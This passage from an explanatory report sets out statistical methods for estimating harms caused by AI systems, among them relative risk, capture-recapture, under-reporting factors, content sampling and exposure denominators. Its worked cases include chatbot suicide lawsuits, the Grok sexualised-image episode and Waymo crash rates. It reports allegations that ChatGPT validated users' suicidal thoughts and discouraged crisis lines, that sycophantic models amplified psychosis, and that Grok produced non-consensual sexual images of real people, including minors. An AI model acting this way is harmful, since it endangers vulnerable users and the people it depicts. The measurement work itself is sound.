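By June 2026, OpenAI faced 18 similar suits from families in a coordinated California proceeding, according to lawyers cited in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (Hamit, 2026). Google faced one over its Gemini chatbot. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over a death.

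Plaintiffs usually claim wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* reports that many of the suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired in February 2026.

The plaintiffs differ in how they say ChatGPT caused harm. Kristie Carrier says it at first referred her daughter to emergency services, but that after updates meant to make it sound more human, it validated her suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from using crisis lines. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the boy's parents say that he had no history of mental health problems before three months of conversations about philosophy, and that police identified those conversations as a contributing factor. In Legal Reader's *Family Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI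 After Death*, the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose say that 18 months of discussing drugs with ChatGPT gave him a false sense of safety.

OpenAI has called the Carrier and overdose cases heartbreaking. It says that the versions involved are no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that it has kept improving how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It also says it trains its models to direct people to real-world help when they express an intent to harm themselves. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's family says that ChatGPT guided the accused gunman, and OpenAI has denied responsibility.

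With complete chat logs, an investigator could establish that the chatbot was present and might find strong evidence that it contributed. It is much harder to determine whether the person would have died anyway. A plaintiff can cite the person's good health beforehand or a change after an update, while a defendant can cite other causes or the times the chatbot recommended help. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted by Homeland Security News Wire, says it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed an individual.

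Some of the arguments on each side have little bearing on cause. Retiring a model affects the future harm rate, but not whether the model contributed to an earlier death. One side may have chosen a disturbing excerpt from a log of thousands of messages. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, urges caution because many of the interpretations in those reports come from relatives and journalists. The evaluator should record such a case as alleged until a court or an independent investigator has examined the evidence. A settlement alone wouldn't change that, since companies settle for many reasons.

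### From single cases to a rate

We can estimate how many harms an AI system caused, without knowing which ones, by comparing groups. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 users of a companion app need hospital treatment for self-harm each year, compared with 20 in every 100,000 otherwise similar people who don't use it. The *relative risk* (RR) is the first rate divided by the second, or 1.5.

If the groups really are similar, 20 of the 30 cases would have happened anyway and ten are extra. The extra cases as a share of all cases among users are the *attributable fraction among the exposed*:

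**attributable fraction = (30 − 20) / 30 = (RR − 1) / RR = 1/3**

With a million users, there would be 300 cases, and the app would account for about 100 of them. The fraction of cases due to the app would be 9% at a relative risk of 1.1 and 80% at a relative risk of 5. At 2 it would be 50%, so some US courts have treated a relative risk above 2 as evidence that an exposure more likely than not caused a plaintiff's illness.

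The formula is simple, but its assumptions are demanding:

- **Without the app, both groups would have had the same rate.** This fails if lonely people are more likely both to use companions and to harm themselves.
- **The harm didn't cause the use.** Someone who is already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because of it.
- **The records treat both groups alike.** If doctors ask about self-harm more often when a patient mentions a chatbot, they will find more cases among users.
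- **The app only adds cases.** If it also prevents some, the formula gives the net excess. It also misses a crisis that the app brought forward from November to March, because the yearly total stays the same.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people in which daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether AI use makes people depressed or depressed people use more AI, so it doesn't justify putting 1.3 into the formula and concluding that AI caused 23% of the depression among daily users. The 1.3 is also an odds ratio, which exaggerates the relative risk when a condition is common. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed, the relative risk would be about 1.23 and the fraction about 18%, even if AI use explained the whole difference.

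### Suicides among chatbot users

About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In a population of roughly 335 million, that is 14.6 per 100,000. If 10 million people with that average risk used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 1,460 of them would die by suicide in a year.

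Many of them would have used the chatbot shortly before they died. If half of all users opened it on any given day, about 730 would by coincidence have done so on the day they died. Some of the logs would mention suicide, since people in crisis talk about it with whoever is available. About 1.2 million users a week do so with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures reported in the Australian Psychological Society's *chatgpt sees one million users in mental distress*.

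If the chatbot raised the risk by 10%, there would be about 1,606 deaths. If it lowered the risk by 10%, there would be about 1,314. Whether it raised, lowered or didn't change the risk, journalists could find dozens of users who died after long conversations with it. Individual cases therefore can't show whether the chatbot affects the rate. A log in which the chatbot urges someone to die is still strong evidence that it contributed to that death.

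Counting every suicide among users would not show whether the chatbot caused harm either, because the expected number depends on who the users are. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* puts suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year, or about 9 per 100,000 people. Ten million users with the world's average risk would have about 900 suicides a year. Ten million people who had turned to the chatbot because of depression would have far more than 1,460. These differences are much larger than the 10% effect the evaluator wants to detect.

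### What the health records show

The Vanderbilt study is among the most informative so far because its raters read the notes and sorted patients into groups. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. The raters judged that AI had mainly amplified an existing condition in 18 of the 28.

Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as more sycophantic, but that would be expected even if the model made no difference. More than half of the 40 months they searched also came after the release, and ChatGPT's user numbers were growing quickly. The excess of first episodes may mean that chatbots bring on psychosis in people who have never had it, or it may mean that first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more. The study can't show whether chatbot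 users are more likely than other people to develop psychosis, because every patient in it had psychosis.

A Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and two researchers judged that 38 of these patients had potentially come to harm, most often through worsening delusions. Nobody had asked patients about chatbots systematically, so 38 out of 54,000 can't be treated as a rate of harm. Such notes became more common over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff (Aarhus University, *New research*). The university stresses that the study doesn't demonstrate a direct causal link.

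Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This suggests that many teenagers get replies they understand as harmful, but it doesn't show how many hurt themselves as a result.

None of these studies gives a relative risk of suicide or psychosis for chatbot users. A better design would compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before a crisis with their use in an earlier week. This would remove stable differences between people, such as a long-standing illness, but a worsening illness could still cause an increase in use. Chat logs would help show whether the worsening or the increase came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that researchers at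 UCSF and Stanford hope to use such logs to learn how chatbots and psychosis are linked.

### Harm averted

Incident databases record people a chatbot may have harmed, but not those it may have helped. The Danish researchers looked for both, and besides the 38 patients with potential harm, they found 32 who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* also cites a few studies suggesting that AI tools built for mental health can improve symptoms, although this may not be true of general-purpose chatbots.

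Suppose that, among the 10 million users with an expected 1,460 suicides a year, the chatbot causes 60 deaths and prevents 100. The total falls to 1,420, a relative risk of 0.97. An analyst who looked only at the rate would conclude that the chatbot was slightly protective, and would miss 60 deaths that better design might have prevented. The incidents alone would make the chatbot look deadly and might lead the analyst to recommend withdrawing it, which would result in a net 40 more deaths a year.

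Claims of harm averted need the same scrutiny as claims of harm. A user who says a chatbot talked them out of suicide may be right, but most people who consider suicide do not die by it, so many of these users would have survived anyway. If the developer predicted how many deaths its chatbot would cause, the evaluator should compare that prediction with the 60 deaths. If the developer predicted the overall effect on suicides, the evaluator should compare that prediction with the net reduction of 40.

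## Estimating how many people were harmed and how badly

After attribution, the evaluator has a list of cases in which the AI system probably contributed to the harm. The list includes only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so the evaluator still has to estimate how many are missing and how serious the harms were, both reported and missing.

### The recorded count as a minimum

The number of genuine cases on the list is a lower bound on the total, as long as the evaluator leaves out duplicates and composite reports. The software of Mengesha and colleagues estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms from 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm, and nearly all of that estimate came from two composite reports. One was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.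 The monitoring question was how many conversations included a harmful reply, and neither report contained that number.

The software's ranges can also be wide. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, it matched 21 entries and estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims.

Mengesha and colleagues still call such counts a "hard lower bound". They argue that because so many harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum. That is probably right for common harms. But the argument assumes heavy under-reporting, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure, so it is weak grounds for rejecting a developer's prediction as too low.

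Duplicates and composites can occur together. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, post sexualised images of real people. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about 3 million images. At least two more entries, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026), cover the same episode. Counting these entries would turn one episode into three incidents, and adding up the images in each could count the same images three times.

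Researchers' own coding can inflate a count too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents and assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable for mapping what can go wrong, but cases coded that way don't belong in a lower bound.

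### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* traces this kind of calculation back to at least 1787, although it became popular much later, among ecologists counting animals.

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A therefore caught 20 of B's 50 incidents, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all incidents, then its 60 are 40% of the total, and the total is 150:

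**estimated total = (cases on A × cases on B) / cases on both = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150**

The two lists contain 90 different incidents between them, so by this estimate both missed another 60. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 120 to 210 for the total. With a smaller overlap, the method becomes very unstable. If only two incidents were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,500, and one more match would lower it to 1,000 while one fewer would raise it to 3,000.

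A study of homeless people's deaths, *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, gives four conditions for using the formula:

- **The population is closed.** Both lists have to cover the same harms, places and period. If A covers only the United States and B covers the world, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.
- **The matching is correct.** If the evaluator fails to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 150 to 200.
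- **The lists are independent.** Being on one list must not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- **Every case has the same chance of being caught.** In practice, this does the most damage when the same cases are easy for both lists to catch.

AI incident databases generally fail the third condition because they draw on the same news. If the press covered 150 harms, and database A picked up 40% of those stories and database B a third, independently of each other, the result would be the lists above, with 60 and 50 incidents and 20 in common. The estimate of 150 would be correct for harms the press covered, but if the press covered one harm in ten, the true total would be 1,500.

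The fourth condition fails in a similar way. Suppose there were 100 dramatic harms and 900 quiet ones, and each database recorded half of the dramatic harms and 2% of the quiet ones. Each database would have about 68 cases, with about 25 in common, and the formula would give roughly 180 harms instead of 1,000. The usual remedy is to estimate the two groups separately. That would work here for the dramatic harms, but the databases would usually have no quiet harms in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

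### How much the shared sources matter

Research on killings by US police shows how large the error can be. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates from 2015 with a list that *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. The news list had 1,086 deaths, the certificates identified 523, and 487 were on both, which gives an estimated total of 1,166, including deaths missing from both. The researchers could not match 95 of the newspaper's cases to a certificate, so they assumed that the official record had classified those as accurately as the rest. By this estimate, the newspaper had found about 93% of the deaths and the official record about 45%.

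Both lists relied partly on what the police disclosed, so they probably weren't independent. We can allow for this by writing the formula in terms of the cases that both lists missed:

**missed cases = dependence × (only on A × only on B) / on both**

The dependence is an *odds ratio*, which is 1 if the lists are independent and above 1 if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. If it is 1, the 2015 lists missed 599 × 36 / 487, or about 44 deaths. Feldman and colleagues also tried a value of about 2.5, the highest found in earlier research on killings in five other countries. That raised the total only to 1,233, because the news list already included nearly everyone on the official one.

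That earlier research, Lum and Ball's *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015), used two less complete lists of US police killings. The government's statisticians had assumed the lists were independent and estimated 7,427 deaths over eight years. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists for each country. When they applied those values to the US lists, the estimate rose to about 10,000.

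AI incident records probably resemble the second case more than the first. In the example with 150 incidents, a dependence of 2.5 would raise the number missed from 60 to 150 and the total to 240. Even 240 would be too low if the press never covers most harms of the kind being counted.

The dependence between two lists can't be estimated from those lists alone, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, reports a strong recommendation to use at least three. The third has to come from a separate source. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, merged its related administrative sources into one list before comparing it with others. An evaluator could likewise merge the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC into a single news list, then compare it with hospital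 records, court filings or calls to a helpline.

### Borrowing a correction factor

If nobody has a second list, researchers could multiply the recorded count by an under-reporting factor from another field, but there is little reason to expect such a factor to fit a chatbot. The best-known factors come from drug safety, and they vary widely even though doctors have had reporting forms for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of the share of side effects that never reach the reporting systems. The median was 94%, which means multiplying the reports by about 17. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or factors from about 6 to 50. In studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%, a factor of about 7.

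Mengesha and colleagues tried a factor from consumer fraud. Surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private group that handles consumer complaints), so they multiplied complaints to the FBI by about 20. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that it associates with AI-generated media. That makes 1.24 million victims, but the factor is doubtful for several reasons:

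- The surveys took place between 2005 and 2017, before deepfake scams were common.
- The 4.8% covers complaints to any of those organisations. The share that reaches the FBI is probably smaller, which would make the factor too low.
- The average loss in these complaints was about $117,000. People who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than someone who loses $50, which would make the factor too high.

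Applying a reporting factor also cannot determine how many of the frauds involved AI. Only about 4,400 of the FBI's investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI. Starting from those gives roughly 92,000 victims, about one-fourteenth of the other estimate.

Multiplying the number of recorded cases also multiplies the random error in it. Three recorded cases are consistent with an underlying average of 0.6 to 8.8, so multiplying by 20 gives a range of 12 to 175. If there are no recorded cases, the estimate is zero whatever the factor.

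A better factor comes from checking how many known cases of the same harm are in the database. If a hospital identifies 50 patients harmed by a chatbot and the database has 20 of them, the factor for similar patients is 2.5. This is another use of capture–recapture and has the same weaknesses.

### Asking people

A survey of a random sample can count harms that no journalist reported and nobody complained about. It works well for common harms that victims recognise, survive and are willing to talk about. In one survey of 3,466 US teenagers, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The sampling error is only about 1.2 percentage points, assuming a simple random sample, so most of the uncertainty is about what the teenagers meant.

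Surveys measure rare harms much less accurately than common ones. Suppose one person in 1,000 has lost money to a cloned voice. A survey of 10,000 people will include about ten real victims. If 0.5% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they assume that an ordinary scam call used AI, the survey will also count about 50 people who were not victims. The estimate is then six times the true number, and a larger sample would not correct it.

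### Sampling content: the Grok images

When the harm is visible online, researchers can take a random sample of the content, count the harmful items and scale up to the total. This method suited the Grok images because the chatbot posted them publicly and an analytics company could count all its posts. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported two estimates, one by the journalists' own newspaper, the *New York Times*, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. A third group, AI Forensics, examined its own sample for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

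| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not scaled up |

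The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so sampling error on the total is only about 30,000 either way. The two scaled estimates differ by 1.2 million, 40 times as much, so the gap must have another cause. Different definitions probably account for much of it. About 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample appeared to be women. That puts women in minimal attire in roughly 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

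The Center counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, so its total would include a picture like the one Elon Musk shared of himself in a bikini. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell which images were altered photos of real people and which were generated from scratch. The OECD's entry nevertheless describes all 3 million as "non-consensual".

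The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Scaling up from the sample gives about 23,000 images, with a sampling range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. By December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported the figure as "at least" 23,000, which presents the middle of the range as its minimum. Classification errors also matter more for rare content. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 500 of the other images in the sample would add about 40 false cases to the 101, so a person needs to check every flagged image.

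None of these figures is a number of victims. Conger and colleagues mention a deepfake forum that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos each. At the same ratio, 3 million images would depict about 265,000 people, but there is no particular reason to think that ratio applies to Grok. To count victims, researchers would have to identify the people in a sample of images and estimate how often each appears in the rest.

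Sampling requests instead of images gives better evidence about consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined 1,000 random opening posts from a 4chan forum and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. But a request may produce no images or dozens, so we can't work out from these posts how many images were made.

### Company logs and expert ranges

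Company logs are usually the best source on harm inside private conversations. The estimate of 4 million harmful US conversations about self-harm in 2025 relies on them indirectly. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's user numbers, kept the roughly 18% of users who are in the US, and scaled up to include other chatbots, which gave 243 million weekly US users by December 2025. OpenAI had said that 0.15% of its users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, about 365,000 of the US users would have such conversations each week. With 8% of replies undesired, that makes about 29,000 harmful conversations a week, assuming one conversation each.

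Every step in such a calculation adds error. If three of the inputs were each 50% too high, the result would be more than three times the true figure. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events. The logs record what the chatbot wrote but usually not what the user did afterwards.

When even rough data are missing, the evaluator can ask experts for a plausible range. Mengesha and colleagues rank the methods in four tiers:

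| Tier | Method | Example | What the result is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Self-driving crashes reported to the US road safety regulator: 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 | The quality of the source (two companies may report the same crash) |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm | How the analyst combines them |
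| 3 | Ask experts for a range | Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors | Who is on the panel |
| 4 | Abstain | Data breaches at large financial firms from AI-assisted attacks | |

The rule is to give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. This limit is needed for cases like facial recognition, where a few wrongful arrests are documented each year, but seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. Unless experts can narrow that gap to a factor of 100, nobody knows even roughly how many people police have wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

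For a Tier 2 estimate, Mengesha and colleagues choose an *uncertainty factor*, then divide and multiply the estimate by it to get a 95% range. They used a factor of two for the harmful conversations, so an estimate of 4 million has a range of 2 million to 8 million. A factor of ten would reach the threshold for giving no estimate. They also cut off any part of the range below the recorded count. With a factor of two, an estimate of 150 would normally range from 75 to 300, but if 90 genuine cases were already on record, the range would be 90 to 300.

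The analyst sets the uncertainty factor by judgement, so the abstention rule only works if the analyst admits how uncertain the estimate is. The top of the range of 10,014 to 110,025 harms is only about 11 times the bottom, so the estimate would easily pass the rule, even though the composites behind it were based on counts of the wrong thing.

### A few incidents can dominate the total

The number of incidents can be a poor guide to the amount of harm because incidents vary so much in size. In the invented year below, incidents with ten times as many victims are only one-fifth as common. Larger incidents are also more likely to be recorded.

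| Victims per incident | Incidents | Total victims | Share recorded | Incidents on record | Victims on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 50 | 150 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 20% | 40 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 50% | 20 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 24,000 | 100% | 8 | 24,000 |
| **Total** | **1,248** | **45,000** | | **118** | **31,350** |

The eight largest incidents make up less than 1% of the total but account for more than half of the victims, a distribution statisticians call *heavy-tailed*. The average is 36 victims per incident, although four in five incidents have only three.

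The average in the record is 266 victims per incident, far higher than the true average, because the record includes all the large incidents but few of the small ones. An evaluator who correctly works out that there were 1,248 incidents and multiplies by 266 would get about 332,000 victims, more than seven times the true figure. Correcting each row separately gives the right answer, so an evaluator should estimate reporting probabilities by incident size wherever the data allow.

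The opposite error occurs when the largest kind of incident hasn't happened yet. If the pattern in the table continued, we would expect 1.6 incidents a year with 30,000 victims each. These would add 48,000 victims in an average year, more than all other incidents combined. But about one year in five would have no incidents of this size, and an evaluator who looked only at such a year would miss more than half of the average annual harm.

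The same problem arises with how badly each person is hurt. The images of children were under 1% of the sexualised images in the Center's sample, but most people would consider them a much larger share of the harm. As with severity levels, reporting the two numbers separately is better than averaging them. For harms measured in money or victims, the evaluator can list the largest incidents by name and give the total with and without them.

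## Comparing harm with use

To judge an estimate of the total harm done by an AI system, an evaluator has to divide it by exposure, meaning how much the system is used. Injuring 500 people in a year would be a disaster for a product with 10,000 users, but for one with a billion users, it might be less than the harm done by whatever the product replaced. Companies rarely publish exposure figures, and Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of this data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

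### Self-driving cars

The best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes the distance its cars drive without a human driver. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles across five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
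|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rates treated as exact because they are based on billions of miles.

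The intervals account only for chance, and some of the choices behind the human rates affect the results more than chance does. Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the interval.

The injury rate for human drivers also depends on location. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company whose cars drove exactly like the local humans would appear three times safer if it moved from San Francisco to Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the human mileage is an annual average.

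Even the unit of a crash rate is easy to get wrong. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, across 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison for a robotaxi fleet, because the fleet's mileage includes only one of the vehicles in a typical collision. Comparing the fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

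The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, provides an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

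According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%, and a stricter or looser idea of a "reasonable person" would also change the estimate.

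IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, but the human crash rates used for comparison probably explain part of the gap. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. IIHS also used the average for the whole urban area, where driving is probably less risky than on the dense city streets that Waymo's cars use. Both would make human drivers look safer and lower IIHS's estimate of the reduction.

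Waymo's cars had 64 crashes while driving without a human supervisor. At the human rate they would have had about 203, and that gap is far too large to be luck. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the sample is tiny, comparing 89 self-driving crashes (all Waymo's, including 25 with a human supervisor) with about 24 million human ones nationwide. The imbalance isn't a problem in itself, because precision depends mainly on the smaller group and the size of the difference. The objection is fair for Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for humans in a small sample.

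The objections to how "human drivers" is defined are stronger. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the result doesn't show that Waymo crashes less often than an attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with very low speed limits, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may drive on slower streets. The age of the cars seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with driver assistance and 92% fewer than all cars. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

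Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless mileage, so Santoro is too generous in calling self-driving cars the one field where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. For the other operators, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. This doesn't require mileage, but it doesn't give a crash rate either. A crash type can make up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes even if the company has fewer of them than human drivers would. For example, vehicle-to-vehicle rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of human drivers', but Waymo had 88 of them where human drivers would have had 169.

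### Growing fleets

Dividing incidents by miles driven can change the apparent trend as well as the level. Abraham and colleagues studied self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count was essentially flat, while incidents per million miles driven in California appeared to fall. They concluded that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explained the number of incidents.

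This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. The fall in the rate had a p-value of 0.274, so a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time if there were no underlying trend. The rate also counts some incidents from other states but only miles driven in California, so an expansion in Texas would add incidents without adding miles.

Mengesha and colleagues used national figures instead. Crash reports to the federal regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while their estimate of miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. To estimate the 2025 mileage, they had to scale up Waymo's total by its share of the industry. That share was 49% by one measure and 68% by another, so they used the average. The rate would still have fallen with either share, to about 4.4 using the lower one or 7.5 using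 the higher.

### Choosing the denominator

Miles driven are an obvious denominator for cars, but most AI systems have several plausible ones. Santoro describes three for AI in hospitals: the model's outputs, the decisions in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and the patient visits in which the system is active.

| Denominator | Number in a year | Injuries per 100,000 | Main weakness |
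|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 2.5 | Clinicians never see most of them |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 125 | Most hospital records don't flag them |
| Patient visits | 10,000 | 500 | Counts visits in which the AI barely mattered |

If the vendor updates the software so that it produces twice as many background outputs, the rate of incidents per output halves, although no patient is safer. AI-assisted decisions seem the best measure of use here, because they are where the system can affect care. If the hospital doesn't record them, patient visits are a reasonable fallback as long as the system's role in a typical visit stays about the same.

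If millions of students start using a chatbot for homework, harmful replies about suicide become rarer per conversation even if the chatbot responds to people in crisis exactly as before. Conversations about suicide are therefore a better denominator than all conversations.

One overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Santoro argues that hospitals should calculate separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, which requires counting both the injuries and the exposure for each group.

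### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful conversations about self-harm shows how to build a denominator from limited data. They scaled up ChatGPT's US user numbers to include other chatbots, using its share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all chatbot users, which gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying these counts by the share of its models' replies that OpenAI graded as undesired in such conversations gives an estimate of the number of bad responses.

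ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. Drawing straight lines between these numbers roughly reproduces the researchers' annual totals:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad response | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
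| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| **All of 2025** | **about 12 million** | **about 33%** | **about 4 million** |

The bad share in 2025 was therefore 0.56 times the share in 2024 (33% divided by 60%). The paper inverts this division, writing it as 3/1.7, but correctly concludes that the harm rate fell.

Annual totals hide the rise and fall in bad responses during 2025. On these inputs, bad responses peaked at about 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Someone who saw only the annual figures would think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

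The fall in the share of bad responses from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Errors in the user numbers or the 0.15% figure mostly cancel out, because they change the numerator and denominator by the same proportion. If the true figure were 0.3%, there would be twice as many conversations and twice as many bad responses, but the share would still fall from 60% to 33%.

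Those assessments used "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. They also didn't include any model older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% figure for the first months of 2024 is a guess. If the tests overstated the share of conversations that go wrong by the same factor in both years, the totals would be too high but the trend would still hold.

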